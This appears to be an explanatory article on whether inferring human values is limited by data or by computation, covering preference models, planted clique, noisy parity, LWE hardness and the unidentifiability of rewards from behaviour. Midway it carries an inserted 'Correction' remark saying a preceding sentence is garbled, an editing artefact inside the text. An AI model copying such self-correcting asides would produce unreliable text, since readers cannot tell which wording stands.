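# Whether learning human values is limited by data or by computation

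## What is the difference between lacking data and lacking computation?

Value learning is the problem of inferring what people want from evidence about them, so that an AI system can act on it. The evidence may be choices between options, demonstrations of a task, spoken instructions, or ordinary behaviour not meant to teach. Engineers rely on inference because nobody has managed to write human values down as a program. The inference can fail because there is too little evidence, or because no computer can finish the necessary calculation in a reasonable time, even with ample evidence. More evidence is the natural remedy for the first failure, while the second calls for a better algorithm or perhaps a different kind of evidence.

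Researchers usually model a person's values as a reward function, which gives each outcome or response a number, with higher numbers for better ones. A travel assistant's reward function might give a train journey 2 and a flight 1. One number per outcome may not fully capture anyone's values, but most of the theorems on the subject start from this model.

A preference comparison is a record that a person judged one of two options better, for example that a reader marked the second of two draft letters as the better one. People do not choose with perfect consistency, so a learner also needs an assumption about how often a choice goes against the reward. Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

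P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the train has a reward of 2 and the flight has a reward of 1, the traveller picks the train about 73% of the time. This rises to 95% if the difference is 3, and falls to 50% if the rewards are equal. Companies that build chat assistants fit a reward function to many such comparisons, then train the assistant to give responses that score well.

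Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the person is pursuing that reward. If a commuter walks to the office along the river every morning although there is a shorter route, the learner concludes that the commuter values the river more than the extra minutes.

### Three obstacles

A learner with unlimited data of a given kind and unlimited computation may still fail, because several reward functions can fit the data equally well. Identifiability is whether unlimited data of that kind would single out the right answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, only differences in reward matter, so adding 5 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, and no number of comparisons can determine the zero point. This ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same, but the next section discusses worse ones.

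A learner is data-limited when its observations are too few or too poor in quality, even if its computation is unlimited. Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner with unlimited computation needs to reach a given accuracy. For example, to estimate how often a person prefers tea to coffee within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, a learner needs about 400 comparisons, however fast its processor is.

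The remaining obstacle is running time. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates it with a salad bar of 30 ingredients. A customer who takes every ingredient that tastes good by itself makes only 30 judgments. But pineapple and sun-dried tomato may each taste good alone and dreadful together, so a customer who wants the best combination has 2³⁰ − 1 salads to consider, a little over a billion. At one salad a second, that takes 34 years. Even at a billion salads a second, a bar of 50 ingredients would take 13 days, and a bar of 100 about 40 trillion years.

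By convention, computer scientists call a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Judging each ingredient separately is feasible by this standard because it takes time proportional to the number of ingredients, *n*. Running times of *n*² or *n*³ would also be feasible, but going through every possible salad takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is not. The standard is rough, since an algorithm that takes *n*²⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to be useful. It has lasted because it does not depend on which computer runs the algorithm.

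A shortage of data is easy to confuse with a shortage of computation. In the salad bar example, which one a learner faces depends on how we assume the person's tastes are structured. If each of the billion combinations has its own taste, unrelated to the rest, the learner needs a billion ratings to find out what the person likes, so it is limited by data. Suppose instead that the taste of a salad is the sum of one number per ingredient and one correction per pair of ingredients. There are then 30 + 435 = 465 unknown numbers, and a laptop can quickly calculate them from 465 well-chosen, exact ratings by solving a system of linear equations. Even with complete knowledge of the person's tastes, the learner may lack the computation to find the best salad at a larger bar, because nobody has a polynomial-time method for choosing the best subset under arbitrary pairwise corrections.

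In that example, the hard part comes after the learning. For value learning, the question is whether the learning itself can be hard in this way, so that no fast algorithm can find the answer even though the data determine it. Problems where no known polynomial-time algorithm can do so form a statistical-computational gap, and a learner in that gap is limited by computation. The standard example comes from the study of random networks and is appealing because everything in it can be counted.

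### A hidden clique among a million nodes

A clique is a group of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known algorithm does this significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

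The planted clique problem is a random version of the clique problem. One person tosses a fair coin for each pair among a million nodes to decide whether to link them, then secretly chooses *k* nodes and adds every missing link among them. Another person, who sees only the finished network, has to find the *k* nodes.

Whether the network holds enough information to identify a planted clique depends on which cliques arise by chance. In a million-node random network, the expected number of 33-node cliques is about 130. For 34 nodes it is less than one in two thousand, and for 40 it is around 2⁻¹⁴². (The usual approximation for the largest chance clique, 2 log₂ *n*, gives 40, which is somewhat high for a network of this size.) A planted clique of 20 nodes is therefore lost among some 10⁴⁴ natural ones, and no amount of computing can identify it. This is the impossible regime. If the planted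 clique has somewhat more than 40 nodes, chance produces no others that large, so anyone who finds a clique of that size has found the planted one.

The clique is hard to find. There are about 10¹⁹² groups of 40 nodes to check. A faster method is to guess 25 members and look for nodes linked to all 25. If the guess is right, nearly every node that passes belongs to the clique, because an outsider has only a one in 33 million chance of passing. But there are still about 10¹²⁵ groups of 25 to try. In general, this kind of search takes about *n* to the power log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of nodes. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

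Fast methods, such as sorting the nodes by their number of links, need a bigger clique. An ordinary node has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500, and a clique member has about *k*/2 more. If *k* is 5,000, members have 2,500 extra links, which puts them five standard deviations above the average, and sorting finds most of them. If *k* is 1,000, they are only one standard deviation above the average, a level that about 160,000 outsiders reach by chance. If *k* is 100, the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for sorting to be useful.

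Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov found a better method in 1998. They wrote the network as a matrix of zeros and ones and computed the eigenvector for its second-largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector combines the small excess of links across all the clique's members, whereas the sorting method looks at one node at a time. Random fluctuations in the matrix have a strength proportional to √*n* and the clique contributes an amount proportional to *k*, so the clique stands out once *k* is some multiple of √*n*. For a million nodes, √*n* is 1,000.

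The problem is in the easy regime when the clique has about 1,000 nodes or more. Between roughly 40 and 1,000 nodes, it is in the hard regime, where the network contains enough information to identify the clique but every known algorithm that finds it takes more than polynomial time. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find cliques well below √*n* in size.

More computation can push the upper border down a little. The algorithm can guess two members of the clique and discard every node that isn't linked to both. When the guess is right, about 250,000 nodes remain, including the whole clique. The square root of 250,000 is 500, so a clique half as large is now enough. The algorithm has to run once for each possible pair, or 5 × 10¹¹ times. Each further halving takes two more guesses and multiplies the running time by about *n*². This method can reach any fixed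 fraction of √*n* in polynomial time. Reaching sizes near log *n* requires a number of guesses that grows with the network, so the running time outgrows every polynomial.

More data can make the problem easy, just as a larger clique can. With a single snapshot of the network, finding a clique of 50 is deep in the hard regime. But suppose we had twenty snapshots in which the clique's links persist and a new coin toss determines each of the other possible links every time. We could then keep only the pairs that are linked in all twenty. An outsider would have about one link left on average, while a member of the clique would still have all 49 links to fellow members. One pass over the nodes would separate the two groups, replacing a search through some 10¹²⁵ possibilities.

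Data and computation partly substitute for each other, so calling a learning problem computation-limited makes little sense without specifying the amount of data. A calculation that is infeasible for a developer with the bare minimum of comparisons may be routine for one with a hundred times as many. Both developers would see data as the bottleneck, and for practical purposes they would be right.

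### A rule that noise makes unlearnable

The exchange does not always work. The best-known apparent failure is learning a parity, also known as exclusive-or. Each example has *n* features, each present or absent. The label is 1 if an odd number of the features in a secret subset are present, and 0 otherwise. For example, someone's taste in holidays would be a parity if they liked trips offering exactly one of sea, mountains and museums, or all three, and disliked every other mix.

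Without noise the problem is easy. Each labelled example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and each unknown is 1 if its feature belongs to the secret subset and 0 if it doesn't. With 1,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, but slightly more than 1,000 random examples are enough to identify the right one. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together until the unknowns separate, finds it in about a billion elementary steps.

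If each label now has a 10% chance of being flipped, 2,500 examples still contain more than enough information to identify the true subset, because a noisy label carries about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a clean one. The true subset agrees with roughly 90% of the labels, and with overwhelming probability no other subset agrees with nearly as many. A learner with unlimited computing power would test all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets and choose the one that agrees with the most labels.

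Gaussian elimination no longer helps, because adding equations also adds their errors. When an algorithm sums 50 of them, the right-hand side is correct with a probability of about 50.0007%, barely better than a coin toss. The chance of drawing 1,000 error-free equations is below one in 10⁴⁵, so waiting for an error-free set is also impractical. The best general method known, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2000, takes on the order of 2 to the power *n*/log *n* steps, which is modestly faster than trying every subset. It also needs about as many examples as steps.

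Unlike the clique problem, noisy parity has no known polynomial-time method, however many random examples are available. As far as anyone can tell, even a million times more data of the same kind would not make the problem easy.

The problem becomes easier with a different kind of data, in which the learner chooses its examples. It can ask about pairs of randomly chosen options that differ in only one feature. The two true labels differ exactly when that feature belongs to the secret subset. With 10% errors, the two noisy labels give the correct verdict in 82% of pairs, so a majority over a hundred pairs settles whether the feature belongs, and 100,000 pairs settle it for all 1,000 features. This works even if the person answering would repeat the same mistake when asked about the same option again, because the pairs vary. This suggests that in value learning, the choice of questions can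 matter more than their number.

(Correction: the last sentence is garbled and should read "For value learning, the choice of questions can matter more than their number.")

The example of a parity of 1,000 features shows only that having enough evidence does not guarantee that an inference is computationally feasible. Nobody supposes that a person's values take this form, and whether real preferences contain anything as hard to infer is an empirical question.

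Learning with Errors (LWE) is a close relative of noisy parity that cryptographers use to build encryption schemes. It replaces arithmetic modulo 2 with arithmetic modulo a larger number *q*, and flipped labels with small errors. Take *q* = 17 and the secret pair (3, 5). The coefficients (4, 2) give 4·3 + 2·5 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17, but the learner sees 6 because of an error of 1. The learner has to recover the secret from many such equations, with hundreds of unknowns. Many theorems about the hardness of learning assume that this is infeasible.

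### What supports a claim of hardness

Nobody can yet prove that planted clique or noisy parity cannot be solved in polynomial time. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Checking a proposed clique of 300 Facebook users means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is quick, but nobody knows whether finding one must be slow. Claims that these problems are hard therefore rest on two kinds of indirect evidence.

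A reduction is a fast procedure that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B. If A is hard, B must be hard too, since a fast algorithm for B would also solve A quickly. In 2013 Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet gave a reduction from planted clique to sparse principal component analysis, the search for a direction of unusual variation that involves only *k* of the measured features. Exhaustive search needs a number of observations roughly proportional to *k*, while the known fast methods need about *k*². Their reduction implies that a fast method that closed this gap would also find cliques that researchers believe no fast algorithm can find.

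The reduction for LWE, which Oded Regev published in 2005, starts from lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and the task presumed to be hard is finding a short step between grid points. Regev showed that an efficient algorithm for typical LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of this task on every lattice, including the most difficult. This is unusually strong support for the hardness of LWE, because most reductions, including those that establish NP-hardness (being at least as hard as everything in NP), concern only the worst case and leave open the possibility that nearly all instances are easy.

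The other sort of evidence is a lower bound for a restricted class of algorithms. Statistical-query algorithms, for example, learn only through averages over the data, with some tolerance for error in each average. Mathematicians can prove, with no unproven assumption, that these algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn parities. The same theorem covers parities without noise, yet Gaussian elimination learns those quickly because it works on individual equations and never takes an average. A bound of this type can therefore rule out a whole family of methods even when a method outside that family works. It is still informative for machine learning, because gradient-based training relies heavily on averages.

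### The assumptions in December 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the blog Computational Complexity published Fortnow's prediction that P and NP differ and that neither people nor machines will prove it in Fortnow's lifetime. According to the same post, the formal answer might not determine which problems can be solved in practice. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, or P might differ from NP while existing software works well on the instances people care about. The second possibility is relevant to value learning, where the instances come from people and not from an adversary who picks the worst case.

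In October 2026 OpenAI disproved another assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, for some constant *c* above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), slightly more slowly than *n*.

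Many theorems that assumed the hypothesis have therefore lost their premise. One of them implied that trying all groups of *k* nodes is essentially the best way to find a clique of size *k* in an arbitrary network. This may still be true, but that theorem no longer supports it. The algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The planted clique conjecture is a separate assumption about random networks and does not depend on the hypothesis.

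The refutation has no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the refutation's parameters that its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Results of this kind are asymptotic, meaning they describe how running time grows as problems become arbitrarily large. Hardness theorems are also asymptotic, so a problem they classify as hard may still be manageable at realistic sizes.

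Hardness assumptions can also become more secure. The Unique Games Conjecture is now a theorem, as *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof by polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT. Many results on how well fast algorithms can approximate an optimum depended on the conjecture, and they now need only the assumption that P differs from NP. Planted clique, noisy parity and LWE do not appear in the headings of that list, which is a selection as of 7 October. This is weak evidence that their status had not changed by that date.

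LWE needs a closer look because of news about lattices on 30 November 2026. Plain LWE uses random coefficients with no pattern and corresponds to unstructured lattices. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE correspond to structured lattices. Their coefficients follow an algebraic pattern, which makes cryptography faster. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, meant to withstand quantum computers, use Module-LWE.

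Anthropic's new attack exploits the pattern. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes it as a quantum algorithm that solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring- and Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, so plain LWE is unaffected. It also found no improved classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security.

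Even for structured lattices, the speed-up currently has no practical effect. It appears as the degree of the algebraic structure grows, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that standardised schemes fix the degree at 256, 512 or 1,024, far below what the attack requires. CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, but expects improvements soon. Separately, researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to build classical attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly less than exponential time.

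Doubts about the structured versions predate these attacks. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) objected that the hardness proof for Ring-LWE assumes the difficulty of worst-case problems on ideal lattices, a structured family that, in the blog's view, no expert would now advise relying on. This objection can hold even if the proof is correct, because a reduction's conclusion is only as credible as its assumption.

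On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They gave no mathematical details, but stated that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards. For theorems about learning, the important distinction is between plain and structured LWE. If a hardness result assumes plain LWE, as a later section's result on comparisons with uneven error rates (Massart noise) does, its assumption is unaffected. If it assumes that Ring-LWE is hard for a quantum learner, the rings and parameters it uses would need to be rechecked.

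## Would unlimited data and computation be enough?

The hardness of a problem like LWE matters for value learning only if the evidence singles out an answer that an algorithm could miss. One way to test whether it does is to remove the limits on both data and computation, as in the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "easy goal inference problem." The learner gets unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. The table includes the person's answer to every question anyone might ask, so further interviews would add nothing. Christiano thought the problem was wide open even in this form.

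### Why prediction is not enough

A learner with the table can predict the person perfectly, but prediction alone only allows it to imitate them. A perfect copy of a club chess player plays club-level chess and makes the same blunders. To play better on the player's behalf, a system also needs the information that the player wants to win and that the blunders were mistakes.

Everyone knows this about chess, but other cases are less clear. Suppose someone sets a 6 a.m. alarm every evening and presses snooze nine mornings out of ten. The table records both habits but doesn't show which is the mistake. The person may want to get up but be weak in the morning, or may want to sleep but be too ambitious in the evening. A system that helps with the alarm has to assume one of these explanations.

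An error model is an assumption about how behaviour departs from what would best serve the person's reward function. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, treats mistakes as random, and as rarer when more is at stake. Applied to the mornings alone, it puts the reward of sleeping about 2.2 above that of getting up, because a difference of that size produces a 90% choice rate. A model with present bias, in which people overvalue immediate rewards, can assign getting up the higher reward and treat snoozing as an error. Predictive accuracy, the usual standard in machine learning, cannot distinguish the two models if both reproduce the whole table.

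Christiano doubted that a model of human error would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Simple error models have worked in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people roughly know what they are doing. It is much less clear that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises this worry as a theorem. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is simply to choose the planner that ignores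 the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

A case with two actions shows how little the behaviour settles. Someone at a drinks machine always takes tea and never coffee. Assume that the person prefers one of the two drinks. A planner then has to specify a drink for each possible preference, so there are four planners:

| Planner | Drink taken if the person prefers tea | Drink taken if the person prefers coffee |
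|---|---|---|
| Takes the preferred drink | Tea | Coffee |
| Takes the other drink | Coffee | Tea |
| Always takes tea | Tea | Tea |
| Always takes coffee | Coffee | Coffee |

Of the eight combinations, four lead to tea, two in each column. A learner that starts with all eight equally likely therefore gives even odds that the person prefers tea or coffee after watching them take tea. If the learner instead assumes a 90% chance that the person always takes the drink they prefer and a 10% chance that they always take the other one, it will be 90% confident that the person prefers tea. That confidence comes entirely from the assumption, and watching the person take tea a million more times will not change it.

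The second planner in the table is anti-rational, and every problem of this kind has a counterpart to it. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in every situation, including ones nobody has observed, so new experiments cannot distinguish them.

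Getting this wrong can lead to a loss close to the maximum. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the machine must choose a drink for the person without knowing the reward function. If it serves tea to someone for whom tea is worth −1 and coffee 1, it loses 2, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a lower expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general version of this bound, which Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. It shows that without assumptions about the planner, every policy risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

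### Does simplicity help?

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a perfectly greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. A program for the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become a program for either pair.

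The negated pair is also about as short as the original. "Take the highest-scoring option" and "take the lowest-scoring option" are equally short instructions, and a minus sign in front of the reward adds almost no length. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the intended pair could have a one-symbol name.

Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not solve the problem, because a planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the behaviour it reproduces. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does not solve it either, because one could use the first absurd pair in some situations and the second in the rest, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

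The authors also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, mainly because it has to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to get such details right. The authors add that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person.

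One can accept all this and still doubt the conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might work by running the person's real planning process on the person's real wants. The absurd pairs would then contain the intended pair and be slightly longer than it. An argument like Armstrong and Mindermann's would also seem to prove that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, which few physicists would accept. So simplicity may be better at ruling out the absurd pairs than Armstrong and Mindermann expect. The objection is weaker for the negated pair, which may differ from the intended pair by only a few symbols, and it would be strange to let so small a difference decide the sign of human values.

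### Milder ambiguities

Most researchers who study identifiability assume a planner and ask what remains uncertain about the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two causes of uncertainty. One is the choice of units and zero point, which doesn't affect behaviour. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves in every environment like an agent with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The other cause is that behaviour in a single environment may not reveal enough about the reward. A small number of well-chosen environments removes this second uncertainty if the agent always acts optimally and the learner can design the environments freely.

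A less obvious ambiguity is called potential shaping. It changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a* as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, and Φ is any bounded function of the state. The added term gives a bonus for entering a state where Φ is high and a matching penalty for leaving it. When the discounted rewards along a path are added up, the extra terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The total for every path from the same start changes by the same amount, so the best path stays the best.

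*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which such changes each type of data leaves open. It shows that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. Suppose a person values three holidays at 3, 2 and 0. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order, which would be the same if the values were 10, 2 and 0. But the difference matters if the person has to choose between the middle holiday and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 1.5 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the person would prefer the middle holiday in the first case and the gamble in the second. If the person's choices have Bradley–Terry noise, they choose the best holiday over the middle one 73% of the time in the first case and 99.97% in the second, so how often they choose each holiday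 shows how far apart the values are. If people's inconsistencies follow some other pattern, distances inferred this way will be wrong.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact formula for the ambiguity when choices have a similar kind of noise with a known strength λ. If π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*, the rewards that fit are

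f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where *v* can be any function of the state and E[v(s′)] is its average over the states that may come next. If choices have no later consequences, γ is zero and the last term disappears. What remains is one unknown constant for each state.

A chat assistant is roughly in this position, with prompts as states and replies as actions. A developer who compares only replies to the same prompt learns their rewards only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. The constant does not affect which reply is best, but it makes scores for different prompts incomparable. A medical answer that scores 5 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 3, and a rule that withholds every reply scoring below zero would have no clear meaning.

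When choices do have later consequences, *v* combines what a person enjoys now with what they expect later. A commuter who walks along the river may like the river, or may like a bakery at the end of the path. Seeing whether the commuter takes a detour that keeps the river but misses the bakery would help to distinguish the two. Cao and colleagues prove that choices in two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in how much the future counts. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to any number of experts who share a reward. It also includes a case, with variables the experts can't control, in which the ambiguity remains.

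A reward learned in only one environment can fail in another. Suppose a bus is late half the time, and a commuter's behaviour shows that taking it is worth 1 on average. The ride could be worth 1 either way, or it could be worth 3 when the bus is on time and −1 when it is late. If the bus becomes punctual 90% of the time, the average is still 1 under the first reward function but rises to 2.6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds of the outcomes change, the old behaviour may put no limit on the new average if the reward depends on the outcome as well as the action.

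None of these results determines the sign of the reward. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, replacing λ and *v* by their negatives turns *f* into −*f* and leaves the behaviour unchanged. This holds in every environment at once, so adding environments does not help. The theorem avoids the problem by taking λ to be known and positive, which amounts to the natural and easily overlooked assumption that people tend towards what is better for them.

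### Where the missing assumption could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term normative assumptions for beliefs about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. One very weak assumption, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the anti-rational reading. But it does not rule out the greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does, because under that reading the person always gets what they want. An assistant that adopted this reading would help the person do what they were going to do anyway, which is imitation again. To go beyond imitation, the learner needs assumptions about which particular actions are mistakes.

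*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which developers label a handful of biases and preferences, and this is enough for an algorithm to make sense of psychology papers, fiction and everything else written about human wants. Without those labels, the algorithm could treat all that writing as mere behaviour rather than as evidence of what people want. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. Armstrong notes that the anchoring bias, in which irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, is formally very close to a taste. In that scenario, the algorithm would make mistakes in cases the labels didn't cover, and making it smarter would not help. People infer one another's wants fairly well, so they must share assumptions about which tendencies are biases and which are preferences.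 Whether an algorithm can learn these assumptions from examples is an empirical question.

The table covers only behaviour, so another possibility is to examine the person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet at poker against Bob. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same call, but an observer could tell from Alice's reasoning which one she has, provided that they knew what each part of that reasoning represented.

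Even a fully known mechanism can leave an agent's preferences in doubt. In another example, Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then press a different one. Flipping the switch may have overridden the agent's preference, changed that preference, or released the agent from a constraint.

People can also say which of their choices were mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid laboratory subjects to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow. One such rule, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and could reconsider when their choices broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to fit the rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a similar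 procedure, hoping the revised choices would measure attitudes to risk better than the originals.

There is little evidence of this kind yet. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of such experiments since 2010, and notes that the main approaches involve some "education" or "preaching", so subjects may be giving in to the experimenter. In a 1974 experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about risk, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational.

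The complete table already contains every such revision, since revising a choice is also behaviour. The revisions help only if the learner assumes that revised choices are closer than first choices to what a person wants. This seems much safer than assuming that people never err. Taken to its limit, the safer assumption leads to the idea of defining values by long reflection, which a later section discusses.

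A system may not need an exact account of a person's values. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. A system designed only to avoid disasters can tolerate a great deal of ambiguity. It can leave open whether the person with the alarm would rather sleep, as long as it correctly infers that the person would rather not be run over. This still assumes that people who jump out of the way of a car are not making a mistake, but hardly anyone would dispute that. However, such a system gets little guidance on questions like how to lay out a city.

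### What the unlimited case implies for the real one

*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) gives a general argument for studying the unlimited case. A solution that works with limited data and computation still works when the limits are lifted, so the unlimited problem can't be harder than the original. For example, a method that could learn someone's values from a year of behaviour would also solve Christiano's problem, by looking up a year's worth of entries in the table. If a problem remains unsolved even with unlimited data and computation, something other than a shortage of them must make it difficult.

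The argument works only if the relaxed problem keeps everything else that the original offers. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem removes the limits on data and computation, but it also excludes assumptions about the planner, which developers are free to make, and evidence from inside the head. Its setting is harder than the real one in those respects, so the theorem does not show that value learning is impossible in practice. It does show that any method that learns values from behaviour alone must rely on an assumption about the planner, even if its designers have not noticed. As johnswentworth also points out, a problem is not hard just because one algorithm with unlimited resources fails to solve it, and choosing the simplest pair is only one such algorithm.

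Success with unlimited data and computation also does not guarantee success in practice. Even if a good error model made the answer unique, there might be no fast algorithm for finding it, as with the secret subset in noisy parity.

Suppose two developers study the person with the alarm. One assumes random errors that are equally likely at any time of day, and the other assumes present bias. Each now has a quantity to estimate and can ask how many days of observation and how much computing time the estimate will take. But as the data accumulate, one may become more confident that the person wants to sleep, and the other that the person wants to get up. More data or computation will not settle their disagreement. They have to decide what counts as a mistake before they can ask whether data or computation limits them.

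## How much data does it take to learn a reward function?

Once the two developers agree on what counts as a mistake, they can ask how many observations they need. We assume for now that the learner has unlimited computation, so it can check any number of candidate reward functions.

### Choosing from a list

The simplest learner has a finite list of possible descriptions of a person's values, one of which is correct. Each description determines which option is better in every comparison, and the person always answers according to the correct one. The learner collects the person's answers to *n* random comparisons and discards every description that conflicts with any of those answers.

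A candidate that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of comparisons survives one random test with a probability below 1 − ε. It survives *n* independent tests with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If there are |H| candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most |H| e^(−εn). That is no more than δ if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the list can be enormous. Suppose a full description of someone's values takes one million bits, about as much as a plain text file of 20,000 words. That allows 2^1,000,000 candidates, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693,000. For 1% error with 99% confidence, the learner needs about 69 million noiseless labels. A thousand people who each make a judgment every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would produce them in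 24 days. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999999% adds only about 1,600 labels.

The million bits are an illustration, because nobody has measured the length of such a description. The bound gives a sufficient number of labels, so fewer may be enough. But a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the learner needs at least a million answers to identify a description of that length exactly, however it chooses the questions.

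Random mistakes raise the price moderately. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, the learner keeps the candidate that agrees with the most labels, and the same kind of argument gives about 173 million labels, or 2.5 times as many. (The next section asks whether any feasible algorithm can find that candidate.)

Prior knowledge reduces the number of labels needed in proportion to the bits it saves. A learner that knows enough about people to need only 10,000 more bits can manage with about 694,000 labels, and one that needs only 1,000 more bits can manage with about 70,000. A prior can also help without ruling out any candidates. If the learner gives each candidate a probability in advance, ln(1/P) replaces ln|H| in the bound, where P is the probability it gave to the correct description. The learner then needs more labels for a person whose values it considered less likely. A language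 model that has read a great deal of human writing should start with a useful prior, but a confident and mistaken prior increases the number of labels needed.

### Rewards built from features

Most practical learners describe each option by *d* numbers, called features, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them. They then fit the weights instead of working through a list of candidate reward functions. For a chat assistant, the features usually come from the last internal layer of a language model, and there may be thousands.

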